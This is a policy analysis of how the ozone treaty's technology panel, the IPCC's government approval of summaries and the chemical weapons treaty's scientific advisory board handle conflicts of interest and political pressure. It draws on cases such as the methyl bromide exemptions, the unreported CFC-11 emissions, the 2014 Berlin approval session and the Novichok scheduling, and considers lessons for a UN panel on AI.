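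The panel can exclude a member with a conflict of interest from decisions on a topic, or from the discussions as well, though the member may still answer colleagues' questions. Most cases should end in an informal agreement, with help from an advisory body made up of the president of the Meeting of the Parties and the working group's two co-chairs. If that fails, TEAP can recuse a member against his or her will only if three-quarters of the other members agree. This high threshold makes it hard for a hostile faction to silence a colleague, but it also protects a member whose conflict is real. The advisers are diplomats, so negotiators have some say in which experts may speak.

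Negotiators do not write the reports, and the rules contain no step at which governments approve or edit them. The experts write by consensus, record minority views, and meet without observers. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) may attach comments to its committees' reports, but it must pass them on unmodified except for factual or editorial corrections that the committee's co-chairs accept. A delegate who finds a factual error can send in evidence and ask for a published correction.

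Members are volunteers. The secretariat pays for developing-country experts to travel and only occasionally finds money for others, so members from rich countries depend on their employers or governments. The panel told delegates that experts struggle to get travel money from their governments, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). A company with a stake in the outcome has an obvious reason to pay instead. Members' declarations of interest at least let outsiders see who pays. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Disclosure of Interest Declaration* (2026), for example, one co-chair of the methyl bromide committee says he is a research professor who has led work on alternatives to the gas.

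### The methyl bromide exemptions

A dispute over the use of methyl bromide in growing strawberries and tomatoes did much to shape these rules. Farmers used the gas to kill pests in the soil before planting. Developed countries had to phase it out by 2005, but a government could apply for an exemption if a use was "critical". The government had to show that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. The methyl bromide committee assessed each application and recommended how much to exempt.

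For 2005, the United States requested an exemption for about 39% of the amount it had used in 1991. The parties could not agree on exemptions in Nairobi in November 2003, so they held the treaty's first extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004, where the United States received about 35%.

The quarrel drew attention to the members of the committee that judged the applications. The committee had 39 members in 2004, and the Ozone Secretariat counted 11 who had served for ten years or more. The Congressional Research Service (2004) noted that methyl bromide producers and agricultural users, along with officials and scientists, had advised on the studies behind the exemptions.

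Commercial ties matter more when experts assess individual applications than when they write a general assessment. An expert who helps estimate how fast the world could give up a chemical has little influence on any one company's sales, but one who assesses a particular application may know the growers who will benefit, or may have helped write the application. The evidence also comes mainly from the applicants, who have little reason to look hard for alternatives to the chemical.

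The extraordinary meeting ordered a review of the committee's membership, covering rotation, expertise and the forms on which members declared their interests. The existing procedure, as the Ozone Secretariat described it, already required anyone who had helped to prepare an application, or who had a financial or professional interest in the result, to leave all discussions of that application. The parties changed the process first. At the end of 2004 they adopted the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference*, which set a fixed timetable under which governments apply by 24 January, and the co-chairs receive the applications by 7 February and distribute them to subgroups of members. Today the committee publishes its initial recommendations in May, and governments can respond before it makes its final ones. In 2006 the parties updated the disclosure rules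 for all of TEAP's bodies, and in 2012 they added the detailed guidelines on recusal.

No reform removed industry from the committee. The sociologist Brian Gareau, in *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), argues that the exemption criteria were a more basic problem than the committee's membership, because they put growers' profits ahead of the ozone layer. He has a point about the criteria, which no recusal rule could fix. "Significant market disruption" is an economic test, and the government that wants the exemption decides whether its growers meet it.

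The exemptions did shrink, though, and the United States sought its last ones for 2016. The committee now criticizes a use that the phase-out never covered, fumigating goods for quarantine and before shipment. In July 2026 it told delegates that methyl bromide in the atmosphere had stopped declining because this use continues, although effective and safer alternatives exist. The committee would be unlikely to volunteer this if it simply protected the gas's users.

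### CFC-11 and the evidence from the air

Disclosure rules can reveal that an expert has a reason to mislead, but not whether the data are right. The protocol depends on governments to report how much of each chemical their industries make, and a government may not know about an illegal factory or may prefer not to investigate. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found unreported production of CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam. Developing countries, the last to phase it out, had to stop production by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006.

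Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues published the discovery in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018). They worked from air samples taken at remote sites. If *B* is the total amount of the gas in the atmosphere and *τ* is the average time it stays there, roughly 52 years, then yearly emissions *E* are

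E = dB/dt + B/τ

where dB/dt is the yearly change in *B*. With no emissions at all, the amount would fall by about 2% a year. It actually fell more slowly, because old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but the decline was steady from 2002 to 2012. Then it slowed by about half. Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, which is an increase of about a quarter. Changes in the circulation of the stratosphere could have accounted for up to half of this but not the rest. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the new source was probably in the north.

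In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using CFC-11. Better evidence of where the emissions came from followed in May 2019, when Matthew Rigby and colleagues published *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan that often receive air from the Chinese mainland. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. They could not trace the rest because there were too few stations near other industrial regions.

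In November 2018 the parties asked the scientific panel and TEAP to investigate. A TEAP task force compared the emissions with what was known about old foam, leaks and chemical plants, and concluded that the most likely explanation was new production of CFC-11 for insulating foam. This work needed people who knew how manufacturers make foam and what equipment CFC-11 production requires. China inspected factories and shut down illegal producers, though it reported finding much smaller quantities than the measurements implied. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to about the average for 2008–2012.

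Scientists used the air samples to detect the violation and later to confirm that it had largely stopped, without permission from the companies or the government concerned. But they discovered the increase five or six years after it began.

The network still has gaps after the scandal. By July 2026 a committee of scientists had identified ten possible sites for new stations, in southern and south-eastern Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and South America. Saudi Arabia and India stressed that hosting a station was voluntary and must not become a form of policing. Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within range of a station would also have to agree to it. The question was sensible because the stations that traced the Chinese emissions were in South Korea and Japan.

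Governments now face a similar problem with HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making a refrigerant. Measured emissions are higher than reported emissions. In 2025 the parties asked the panels for more analysis and asked governments to explain how they arrive at their figures. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reported that the discrepancy was still a concern when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026.

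### Do industry experts inform or protect?

The usual argument for including industry members is that nobody else knows what is technically possible. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson credits much of the treaty's rapid progress to its technology panels. He argues that companies sent good engineers because they came home with solutions to their employers' problems.

A recent example is the fire suppression committee's work on halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas that puts out fires in aircraft engines and cargo holds. In July 2026 the committee told delegates that aircraft now in production would need halon for at least 50 years, but supplies would run out around 2035, give or take four years. A possible replacement exists, but the aviation industry will not commit to it without confidence that it will still be usable in 12 to 25 years. The replacement may fall under new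 restrictions on PFAS, a large family of fluorine compounds that includes some very persistent pollutants. An outsider could estimate the remaining stock of halon but would find it much harder to learn why manufacturers were waiting.

The same advice also suits companies that oppose restrictions on PFAS, and TEAP did more than describe the delay. It told delegates that the public wrongly treats all PFAS as long-lasting poisons, and it argued for more consistent regulation between jurisdictions. When European Union delegates raised questions, the panel answered that it is always "policy neutral". That is hard to accept, because a call for regulators to align their rules is a policy recommendation, which the panel's terms of reference forbid. The panel may well be right that PFAS differ greatly from one another, but delegates could not easily tell whether they were hearing scientific judgement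 or an industry position.

Competition between companies offers some protection. Firms that sell a substitute gain from a faster phase-out, so their employees have reason to challenge a claim that no substitute works. *Review the Methyl Bromide Critical Use Exemption Process Under the Montreal Protocol* (2005), the record of a House Agriculture subcommittee hearing, includes a written submission from Dow AgroSciences, which sold a competing fumigant. This check is weaker where a whole industry wants the same answer. AI developers compete with each other, but none sells a substitute for AI, so rivalry may do less to balance the technology-company employees on the UN's AI panel.

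Judging by the ozone evidence, excluding industry would have been a mistake. TEAP needed knowledge of foam production to explain the CFC-11 emissions, and its advice on halon would have been less thorough without industry members. But the methyl bromide dispute showed that industry members are a poor choice to judge individual applications, and their accounts are much more useful when someone can check them against measurements that companies do not control.

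### Money and workload in 2026

TEAP's most contentious task in 2026 was estimating, as it does every three years, how much developing countries will need from the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for them to comply with the treaty. Costs have risen because developing countries must finish phasing out one group of refrigerants by 2030 while cutting their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases that the parties added to the treaty in Kigali in 2016.

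In May the panel's task force estimated the funding needed for 2027–2029 at between $1,282 million and $1,755 million. At the July working group, donors objected that the task force had relied on the maximum consumption the treaty allows instead of actual consumption. The American delegation called the scenarios "maximalist". Developing countries wanted more costs included, such as digital tools and the disposal of old refrigerants. Delegates argued for most of the week over what to ask the task force for next, and settled on a list that included new scenarios and the use of past costs.

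| Multilateral Fund | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Agreed for 2021–2023 | 540 |
| Agreed for 2024–2026 | 965 |
| TEAP's estimate for 2027–2029, May 2026 | 1,282–1,755 |
| TEAP's revised estimate, autumn 2026 | 1,230–1,692 |
| Reported agreement for 2027–2029 | 695 |

The revised estimate, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the November meeting, was only about 4% lower at each end of the range. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) put the final agreement at $695 million. If that is correct, governments settled on little more than half of the panel's lowest figure. Negotiators had some influence over the estimate because they chose the scenarios, but they could not edit the published figure, so those who wanted to pay less had to do so openly.

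The experts are stretched. TEAP has 19 members and relies on more than 150 volunteers across the panel and its committees. Many have served for well over a decade, and the panel expects some to leave once they finish the current four-yearly assessment. It has proposed splitting the overloaded medical and chemicals committee into two formal subcommittees. When the United States asked how it had consulted the committees about restructuring, TEAP admitted that asking them whether they should be restructured might have produced biased answers. The parties have put off a decision.

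The secretariat that supports the panels has a separate, much smaller trust fund, with a budget of $5.9 million for 2026, and some governments do not pay their contributions to it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026) projected that the fund's cash would fall from $4.7 million at the end of 2025 to between $3.4 million and $3.9 million a year later. At this rate the fund would drop below its required reserve by 2031, and the secretariat has warned that it could then no longer serve the parties.

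Hostility between governments has so far done less damage than unpaid bills. In July Russia and several EU members argued over which regional group the Central Asian states belong to, a dispute that had already delayed appointments to the committee that deals with violations. The panel's work continued, and American and Iranian delegates both questioned it about the same funding estimate. According to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026), Iran's representative told the Kigali meeting in November that US and Israeli attacks had delayed his country's ratification of the HFC amendment. In the same speech, he called for continued cooperation on the ozone layer.

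## Government approval of climate panel summaries

Governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report line by line. This gives them much more control than negotiators under the ozone treaty, who can question their experts' reports but cannot edit them. Supporters think line-by-line approval commits governments to the findings. Critics, including some IPCC authors, have watched delegates use it to remove findings that might hurt them in negotiations.

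The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988. Its members are governments, and any country in the UN or the WMO can take part. The panel does no research of its own. Scientists in three working groups review published studies on the physical climate, the effects of warming, and ways to limit emissions (mitigation). Each group produces a volume of well over a thousand pages and a Summary for Policymakers of a few dozen pages. Governments negotiate climate agreements separately, under the 1992 UN climate convention.

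### How the panel makes a report

Governments are involved from the start. A scoping meeting of experts, officials and other users drafts an outline, and the member governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, schedule and budget. *Governmental Approval*, by the political scientist De Pryck, draws on observations of the panel's sessions between 2014 and 2022 and reports that some delegates have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" even in an outline, which contains little more than chapter titles and bullet points.

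Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's bureau, a small group of scientists elected by governments, chooses among the nominees and can add other experts. In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) tells the bureau to aim for a range of views and regions, normally with two or more authors from developing countries. The authors are volunteers and write without government supervision until the reviews begin.

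Experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. Each review usually lasts eight weeks. Authors must respond to every comment, and the panel later publishes the comments and responses. The 2014 mitigation volume received more than 38,000 comments. Governments also comment in writing on the summary one last time before they meet to approve it.

The panel has three levels of endorsement, and only the summaries go through the strictest.

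| Level | What governments do | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Agree on every line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Agree section by section | The longer part of the synthesis report, which combines the volumes |
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing each line | The full volumes |

An approval session usually takes a week. The authors sit on a podium, delegates propose changes, and the authors suggest wording consistent with their chapters. If many delegations disagree about a sentence, the chair sends it to a "contact group" led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. The procedures also allow a footnote that records a disagreement, but De Pryck finds that governments dislike being named in one.

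### What the authors can refuse

The panel's written rules provide only that the lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure the summary matches the full report, though people often describe them as having a veto over changes that contradict the chapters. Their power comes from their ability to object in public, since the panel could hardly publish a summary that its own scientists had disowned. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice but became more cooperative after the authors threatened to resign.

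The authors can resist false statements much more easily than omissions. If a delegate proposes a sentence that the chapters don't support, the authors can point to the contradiction. But a summary that leaves out a finding is still consistent with the chapters, so a government that cannot change a sentence can try to have it removed. Because the session works by consensus, one determined delegation may be able to get the sentence removed.

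Under the rules, the authors may alter a full volume after governments accept it, where necessary to match the approved summary, but must list the changes in writing.

### The Berlin session of 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin to approve the mitigation summary, while governments were negotiating the agreement they would reach in Paris the following year. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records the arguments almost sentence by sentence.

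The worst dispute was over how to group countries. The authors had grouped them by the World Bank's four income levels to show whose emissions were growing. They explained that, of the indicators they had assessed, income was the most important determinant of emissions, and that four groups separated the countries well. The choice was politically awkward because the 1992 convention gives a fixed list of developed countries heavier obligations than the rest. Charts by income would have separated the fast-growing middle-income economies from poor countries that emit very little.

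Several developing countries objected that the World Bank's categories had no place in climate policy. They said that sorting countries by a single year's income was biased and ignored history, including the past emissions of rich countries. They suggested grouping countries by region, or simply as developed and developing. The authors replied that these groupings would hide the poorest countries.

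A contact group argued about this for three days. On the last day the authors offered to keep roughly the same four groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote. This proposal also failed. The session deleted the figures that used income groups and another that used regions, and then the related paragraphs, because delegates could not agree on what to call the countries. One delegation asked to keep references to the chapters that contained the missing analysis, but China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those that refused, and the session removed the references too.

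Delegates separately cut much of the section on international cooperation. Stavins (2014), a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter behind it, published a letter of complaint to the working group's leaders in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* The section covered sensitive subjects such as the performance of the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. Delegates reached it at about 10 p.m. on the last Friday, and a contact group had two hours to find acceptable text. Several of the group's members introduced themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks. The group removed any text that made even one government uncomfortable, which Stavins estimated was almost 75% of the section.

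Stavins thought that asking negotiators to approve an assessment of their own negotiations created an "irreconcilable conflict of interest", though he did not blame the delegates, who were doing their jobs. The working group's three co-chairs replied in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014) that the authors had also agreed to the final text and that the chapters were unaffected. Both points are true, but authors may agree to a shorter text after midnight because the alternative may be no text, so their agreement does not show that they think it adequate.

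Other findings stayed in the summary that week despite similar objections. The draft attributed 80% of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted to cover the period since 1970 and to drop the words "fossil fuels". The final sentence attributes about 78% of the growth since 1970 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and adds that the share was similar after 2000. Several developing countries also tried to delete the finding that global emissions fall by 40–70% by 2050 in the scenarios most likely to keep warming below 2°C. The summary kept that figure, alongside figures for less ambitious scenarios.

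Some sentences stayed in the summary in a weaker form. The authors had opened one section by stating that emissions rose faster from 2000 to 2010 than in any of the previous three decades. After China, Canada and others objected, this became a statement that emissions had "continued to increase", with larger increases "toward the end of this period". The next sentence gave the growth rates, so an attentive reader could still work out what the authors had meant.

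The authors could keep these findings because they could express them accurately in other ways. They had no such alternative for the income groups, since any chart of emissions by country group would have favoured someone's position in the talks.

### What studies of the summaries have found

Berlin was unusual. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from 2007 to 2014. Every summary grew, by 17% to 53%. Sensitive passages often grew the most, and the severe cuts came where no consensus was reached.

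| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final summary |
|---|---|---|
| Observed warming (2013) | 132 | 217 |
| Total emissions over time and climate targets (2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation (2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate convention's objective (2014 synthesis report) | 156 | 0 |

By this count, the section on international cooperation lost 66% of its words, a little less than Stavins estimated.

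Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. The summary's drafters had made 598 of them before the approval session, in response to written comments. These were mostly about clarity, scientific rigour and explanation, while changes made during the session were more about policy relevance, examples and emphasis. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from written review, which a panel could keep without giving governments a veto over each line.

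The classification needs some caution because the researchers were judging a process they knew from the inside. One of them, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group that wrote that summary. He called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* Word counts also don't show whether added text usefully explains a finding or weakens it with caveats. De Pryck notes that other researchers have accused governments of adding vague terms and qualifications, which would also lengthen a summary.

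Careful preparation seems to help. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed text on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that the world can emit before exceeding a given level of warming. According to *Changing climate change*, the chapter's authors had heard that some governments disliked the idea and had prepared their chapter for objections. The carbon budget was reportedly the last part of the summary that governments approved, and by Mach's count the text on total emissions nearly doubled in length.

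Governments also exert influence before the approval session. Bayer and Crippa (2025), in *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, studied governments' written comments on a draft summary and linked attempts at influence to national interests. Ending line-by-line approval would therefore not end the pressure, but authors can reject a written comment if they explain why, whereas a delegation at the session can hold out until it gets its way.

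### The glacier error and the review of 2010

Line-by-line approval offers little protection against mistakes in the chapters, which governments accept without discussing each sentence. One chapter of the 2007 report contained the badly mistaken claim that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The error came to light soon after the "Climategate" affair of 2009, in which leaked emails led critics to accuse climate scientists of suppressing opposing views. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, a review of such bodies, describes how the two episodes together pushed the panel to change its procedures.

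The UN secretary-general and the panel's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, for an independent review. The council reported in August 2010 and recommended changes to the panel's management, its openness about how it chose authors and sources, and its treatment of uncertainty. Governments adopted the first reforms that October, on errors, uncertainty and the use of sources outside scientific journals. In May 2011 they created an executive committee and adopted the panel's conflict-of-interest policy. In November they added disclosure forms and rules for applying the policy, and the IPCC (2011) also revised its procedures for reviews and approval sessions.

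The conflict-of-interest policy requires the panel's elected leaders, authors, review editors and technical staff to disclose interests that could bias their work. It understandably does not cover government delegates, who attend to represent an interest. The policy therefore could not address the conflict Stavins described three years later. The ozone treaty's technology panel avoids that conflict by excluding government representatives.

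### Does approval bind governments?

Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers regard the panel highly, and notes that campaigners now cite the summaries as evidence in court.

Some authors defended the process even after Berlin. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014), in *Political implications of data presentation*, argued that shielding the summary from governments would probably make it less relevant to policy. David Victor, another author of the mitigation report, told National Geographic (2014) that diplomats and scientists would ideally be more clearly separated. Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair, rejected the charge that the text had become a summary "by policymakers". But he also warned that the panel would lose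 relevance unless it found a way to present assessments of climate policies in approved summaries, according to the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014).

Approving a summary can commit a government only loosely to its findings. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming. The United States had a statement added to the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the climate talks that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

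Approval probably makes it harder for a government to deny basic findings, such as that the climate is warming and that people are causing it, but it cannot make a government act on them. Its drawback is greatest where negotiators most need an independent account, because participants in a negotiation have the most reason to remove the findings that matter most to it. In 2023, Finland tried to have the latest synthesis summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. According to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Saudi Arabia resisted and the line did not appear.

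### The seventh assessment and the American withdrawal

Governments can also hold up a report by refusing to agree on its schedule. At a session in Hangzhou, China, that ended on 1 March 2025, they approved the outlines of the three main volumes of the seventh assessment but not the dates for finishing them. Many governments wanted the volumes in time for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that is due to end in 2028. Others, including China, India and Saudi Arabia, argued that this would rush the work and make it harder for developing countries to take part. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* warned that delay could leave the stocktake without the most recent science. Governments met in Lima in October 2025 and again failed to settle the timetable.

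The United States sent no delegation to Hangzhou. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC and the climate convention. American scientists can still write for the panel, because observer organisations can nominate them and the bureau can choose authors whom no government has nominated. A later administration could also return to the panel, because its procedures define its members as the countries that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization.

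The withdrawal of the United States shows that approval commits only the governments that take part. A government that stays away can no longer block a sentence, so the text may become clearer, but that government has not agreed to the text. This matters because the United States is the world's second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases.

### Too slow for AI?

The climate panel takes six to seven years to complete each assessment (Oweke, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*), while the UN's AI panel must report every year. No government approves the AI panel's text. At the doubling rates the AI panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow by a factor of about 1,250 to 260,000 in six years, so the climate panel's schedule is too slow for assessing AI capabilities.

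Line-by-line approval takes only about a week of those years. Most of the time goes into planning, drafting and review. Two eight-week reviews alone would take almost four months, during which the same task length would grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.9. A body that reports on AI could shorten the reviews and ask governments to approve only a few pages, but this would probably hurt countries with few experts. Hughes found in *Politics of Approval* that governments often receive the final draft of a climate summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens, and a large delegation can cope with that far better than a small one.

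An AI summary would also contain contentious material, like the income groups in the climate summary. Delegates might accept a general statement that models are improving quickly but dispute the specific facts that AI negotiators would need, such as a chart ranking countries by the ability of their models or an estimate that a company's next model would exceed a treaty limit.

### A proposal for NeurIPS

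*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposed adapting the climate panel's process without handing it to governments. NeurIPS is the leading AI research conference, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani argued that the AI field already had ways to produce evidence and some ways to review it, but no established process for scientists to work out what they agreed on. The paper predates the UN's AI panel.

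Bommasani suggested three low-cost trials: a standing working group that would meet throughout the year, a special track for papers that try to build consensus, and debates at the conference with surveys of researchers before and after. The first topics could be technical questions that delay regulation. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires some developers to test their models with "state of the art" methods, and researchers could try to agree on which tests qualify. They could also consider how to decide which models a law should cover. The Biden administration had required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good measure of risk.

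A yearly conference suits the pace of AI much better than a six-year cycle. Bommasani also wanted to keep the climate panel's practice of stating uncertainty in standard terms, so that scientists don't have to pretend to agree. The paper acknowledges that seeking consensus can play down extreme possibilities, which is a serious problem in a field where experts disagree most about extreme risks.

Bommasani overstates the climate panel's safeguards. He writes that scientists can veto changes that do not reflect the scientific consensus, but in Berlin that power did not stop governments from deleting accurate text. NeurIPS would avoid that problem by leaving governments out, but then no government would have agreed to anything, and companies could replace governments as the main source of pressure. The conference depends heavily on AI industry funding, and industry researchers are prominent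 among its participants and leaders. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. Those rules keep reviewers from judging papers by their colleagues and collaborators, which is much easier than finding enough AI experts with no stake in how governments regulate AI.

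## Science advice under the chemical and biological weapons treaties

A government that holds out in a climate approval session can get a sentence removed from a summary, but in the talks on biological weapons it can prevent a scientific panel from being created. Nearly every country belongs to both the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The chemical treaty has had a scientific advisory board since the late 1990s, while members of the biological treaty began negotiating over one after a decision in 2022 and still had no agreement in early December 2026.

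### A board that reports to one official

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the chemical treaty. A director-general heads its staff, and its inspectors visit factories. The treaty requires a Scientific Advisory Board, so nobody had to persuade governments later that the OPCW needed one. According to OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), governments still had not agreed on the board's terms of reference when the treaty took effect in April 1997. They adopted them that December.

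Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), governments nominate candidates, and the director-general picks 25 after consulting those governments. Members come from universities, chemical companies, military organisations and similar institutions. They serve in a personal capacity for up to two consecutive three-year terms. They meet in closed session and adopt their reports by consensus, but if they cannot agree on a conclusion, they record the minority view.

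The director-general has a lot of power over the board. He or she can add items to its agenda, ask a member with a conflict of interest to leave, and dismiss a member for serious misconduct. The board reports to the director-general, who advises governments, and its members may communicate formally with governments only through OPCW staff. This protects the experts from negotiators, who neither approve nor edit the board's reports, but it makes the board's independence depend heavily on one person. By contrast, the ozone treaty's technology panel can recuse a member against their will only if three-quarters of the other members agree.

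Governments can also ignore the board's advice, as they did on how to treat salts of controlled chemicals. Some chemicals that the treaty controls can exist as a base or as a salt, and the two forms generally have similar toxicity. In 1998 most board members recommended treating both forms alike. Meetings of government experts did not support this in 2000 or 2004, and the question stayed on a list of outstanding issues. OPCW staff later found that the change would most affect declarations of chemicals with widespread industrial uses. The board repeated its recommendation in OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012).

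### The working group on AI

For subjects that need more specialised knowledge, the director-general can set up a temporary working group with a fixed question and deadline. A board member chairs the group, and outside experts can join. The board reviews the group's report and may comment on it, but must attach it unchanged to its own annual report.

The working group on AI grew out of a recommendation by the board (OPCW, 2025). It ran for one year, 2025, and had 15 members. They included employees of Google DeepMind and the software company Chemical.AI, and the chair worked for the consultancy Accenture. The European Union and the United States paid for its activities, and China hosted one of its three full meetings, in Shanghai.

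The group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers chemistry software, automated laboratories and inspectors' training, among other topics. The members warned that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. They worked mainly from 26 presentations, ten of them by members of the group, which is a weak basis for estimating the size of that reduction. One member and one of the 13 outside speakers came from Chemical.AI. The members also used Anthropic's Claude to combine their contributions into draft text.

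The temporary group on AI under the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that AI was changing too quickly for any single, time-limited assessment to be enough. It recommended that the OPCW keep monitoring AI through its staff, expert meetings or new groups under the board. The group's mandate had expired by the time it published this in March 2026. Although the board is a standing body, its most detailed work on AI depended on this temporary group, with money from two donors. Members must disclose each year who pays for them to attend working groups, so the director-general can see at least some of this support.

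### What the board knew about Novichoks

The chemical treaty bans making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon. It also contains three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors can check. A nerve agent that is not on the schedules is still illegal as a weapon, but inspectors are more likely to miss it.

In 2008 Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet scientist, published a book describing secret Soviet research on a new class of nerve agents, the Novichoks ("newcomers"). The book included their chemical structures, some of which the schedules did not cover. The board gave the subject one paragraph in its 2012 report. It noted that the compounds were reportedly very toxic and had no recorded industrial use. But it had found very little in the open literature, and no peer-reviewed research confirmed that the agents existed or had these properties.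 The board therefore said it was "not in a position to make further comments".

Elsewhere in the same report, the board said that inspectors could not analyse unlisted poisons of this kind themselves and had to send samples to outside laboratories. It called this "a weakness in detecting the re-emergence of chemical weapons".

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after coming into contact with the same poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In a briefing after the attack, POST, the British parliament's science office, noted that Novichoks met the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon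 but, unlike other nerve agents, were not in its schedules. Many details about them were still secret or unknown.

Only a member state can propose a change to the schedules, and the board advises on proposals. In November 2019 the members made their first changes to the schedules, adopting by consensus one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. Together these added Novichoks and another group of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the strictest list. The new entries took effect in June 2020, about twelve years after Mirzayanov's book came out.

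### The cost of relying on published research

The board had good reason not to endorse the book, because governments would have trusted the board less if it had vouched for one man's account and been wrong. Confirming the chemical structures in public might also have helped other poisoners, so governments that knew more had a reason to keep quiet.

But the board could have prepared for Novichoks without endorsing anything. In its 2012 report, it advised the OPCW to start developing ways to detect incapacitating chemicals, which are meant to disable people without killing them, and to collect reference data, although it also lacked technical information about specific candidates. It made no such recommendation for Novichoks, and so gave up its best chance to be useful before the attack.

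Peer review is a poor test for claims about a secret weapons programme, because the people who know most are not allowed to publish. Some board members may have been in this position themselves, since the rules call for experts from military organisations. The board treated an unconfirmed claim as if it were no evidence at all, and Albert Latter made a similar mistake in 1960 when he dismissed the Soviet report on the Kirgizia explosion. Governments could have acted on a statement, made with low confidence, that the agents probably existed.

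Listing the poison earlier would probably not have prevented the attack on the Skripals. Using it was already illegal, and whoever made it was very unlikely to declare it. The main benefit would have been better detection and more time for laboratories and doctors to prepare.

### Did the dispute with Russia damage the board?

OPCW staff, not the Scientific Advisory Board, investigate attacks, with the help of laboratories whose names the organisation keeps secret. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) describes Russia's attempts to discredit the investigations in Syria and Salisbury, although Russia had approved the procedures when the OPCW developed them.

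The board kept working. It began a five-day session 15 days after the Salisbury poisoning, with a British chair, Christopher Timperley, and a Chinese vice-chair, Cheng Tang. According to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Twenty-Seventh Session* (2018), its members completed their recommendations for the 2018 review conference. They finished the next set in September 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Sixth Session* (2023). Four new members joined in 2025.

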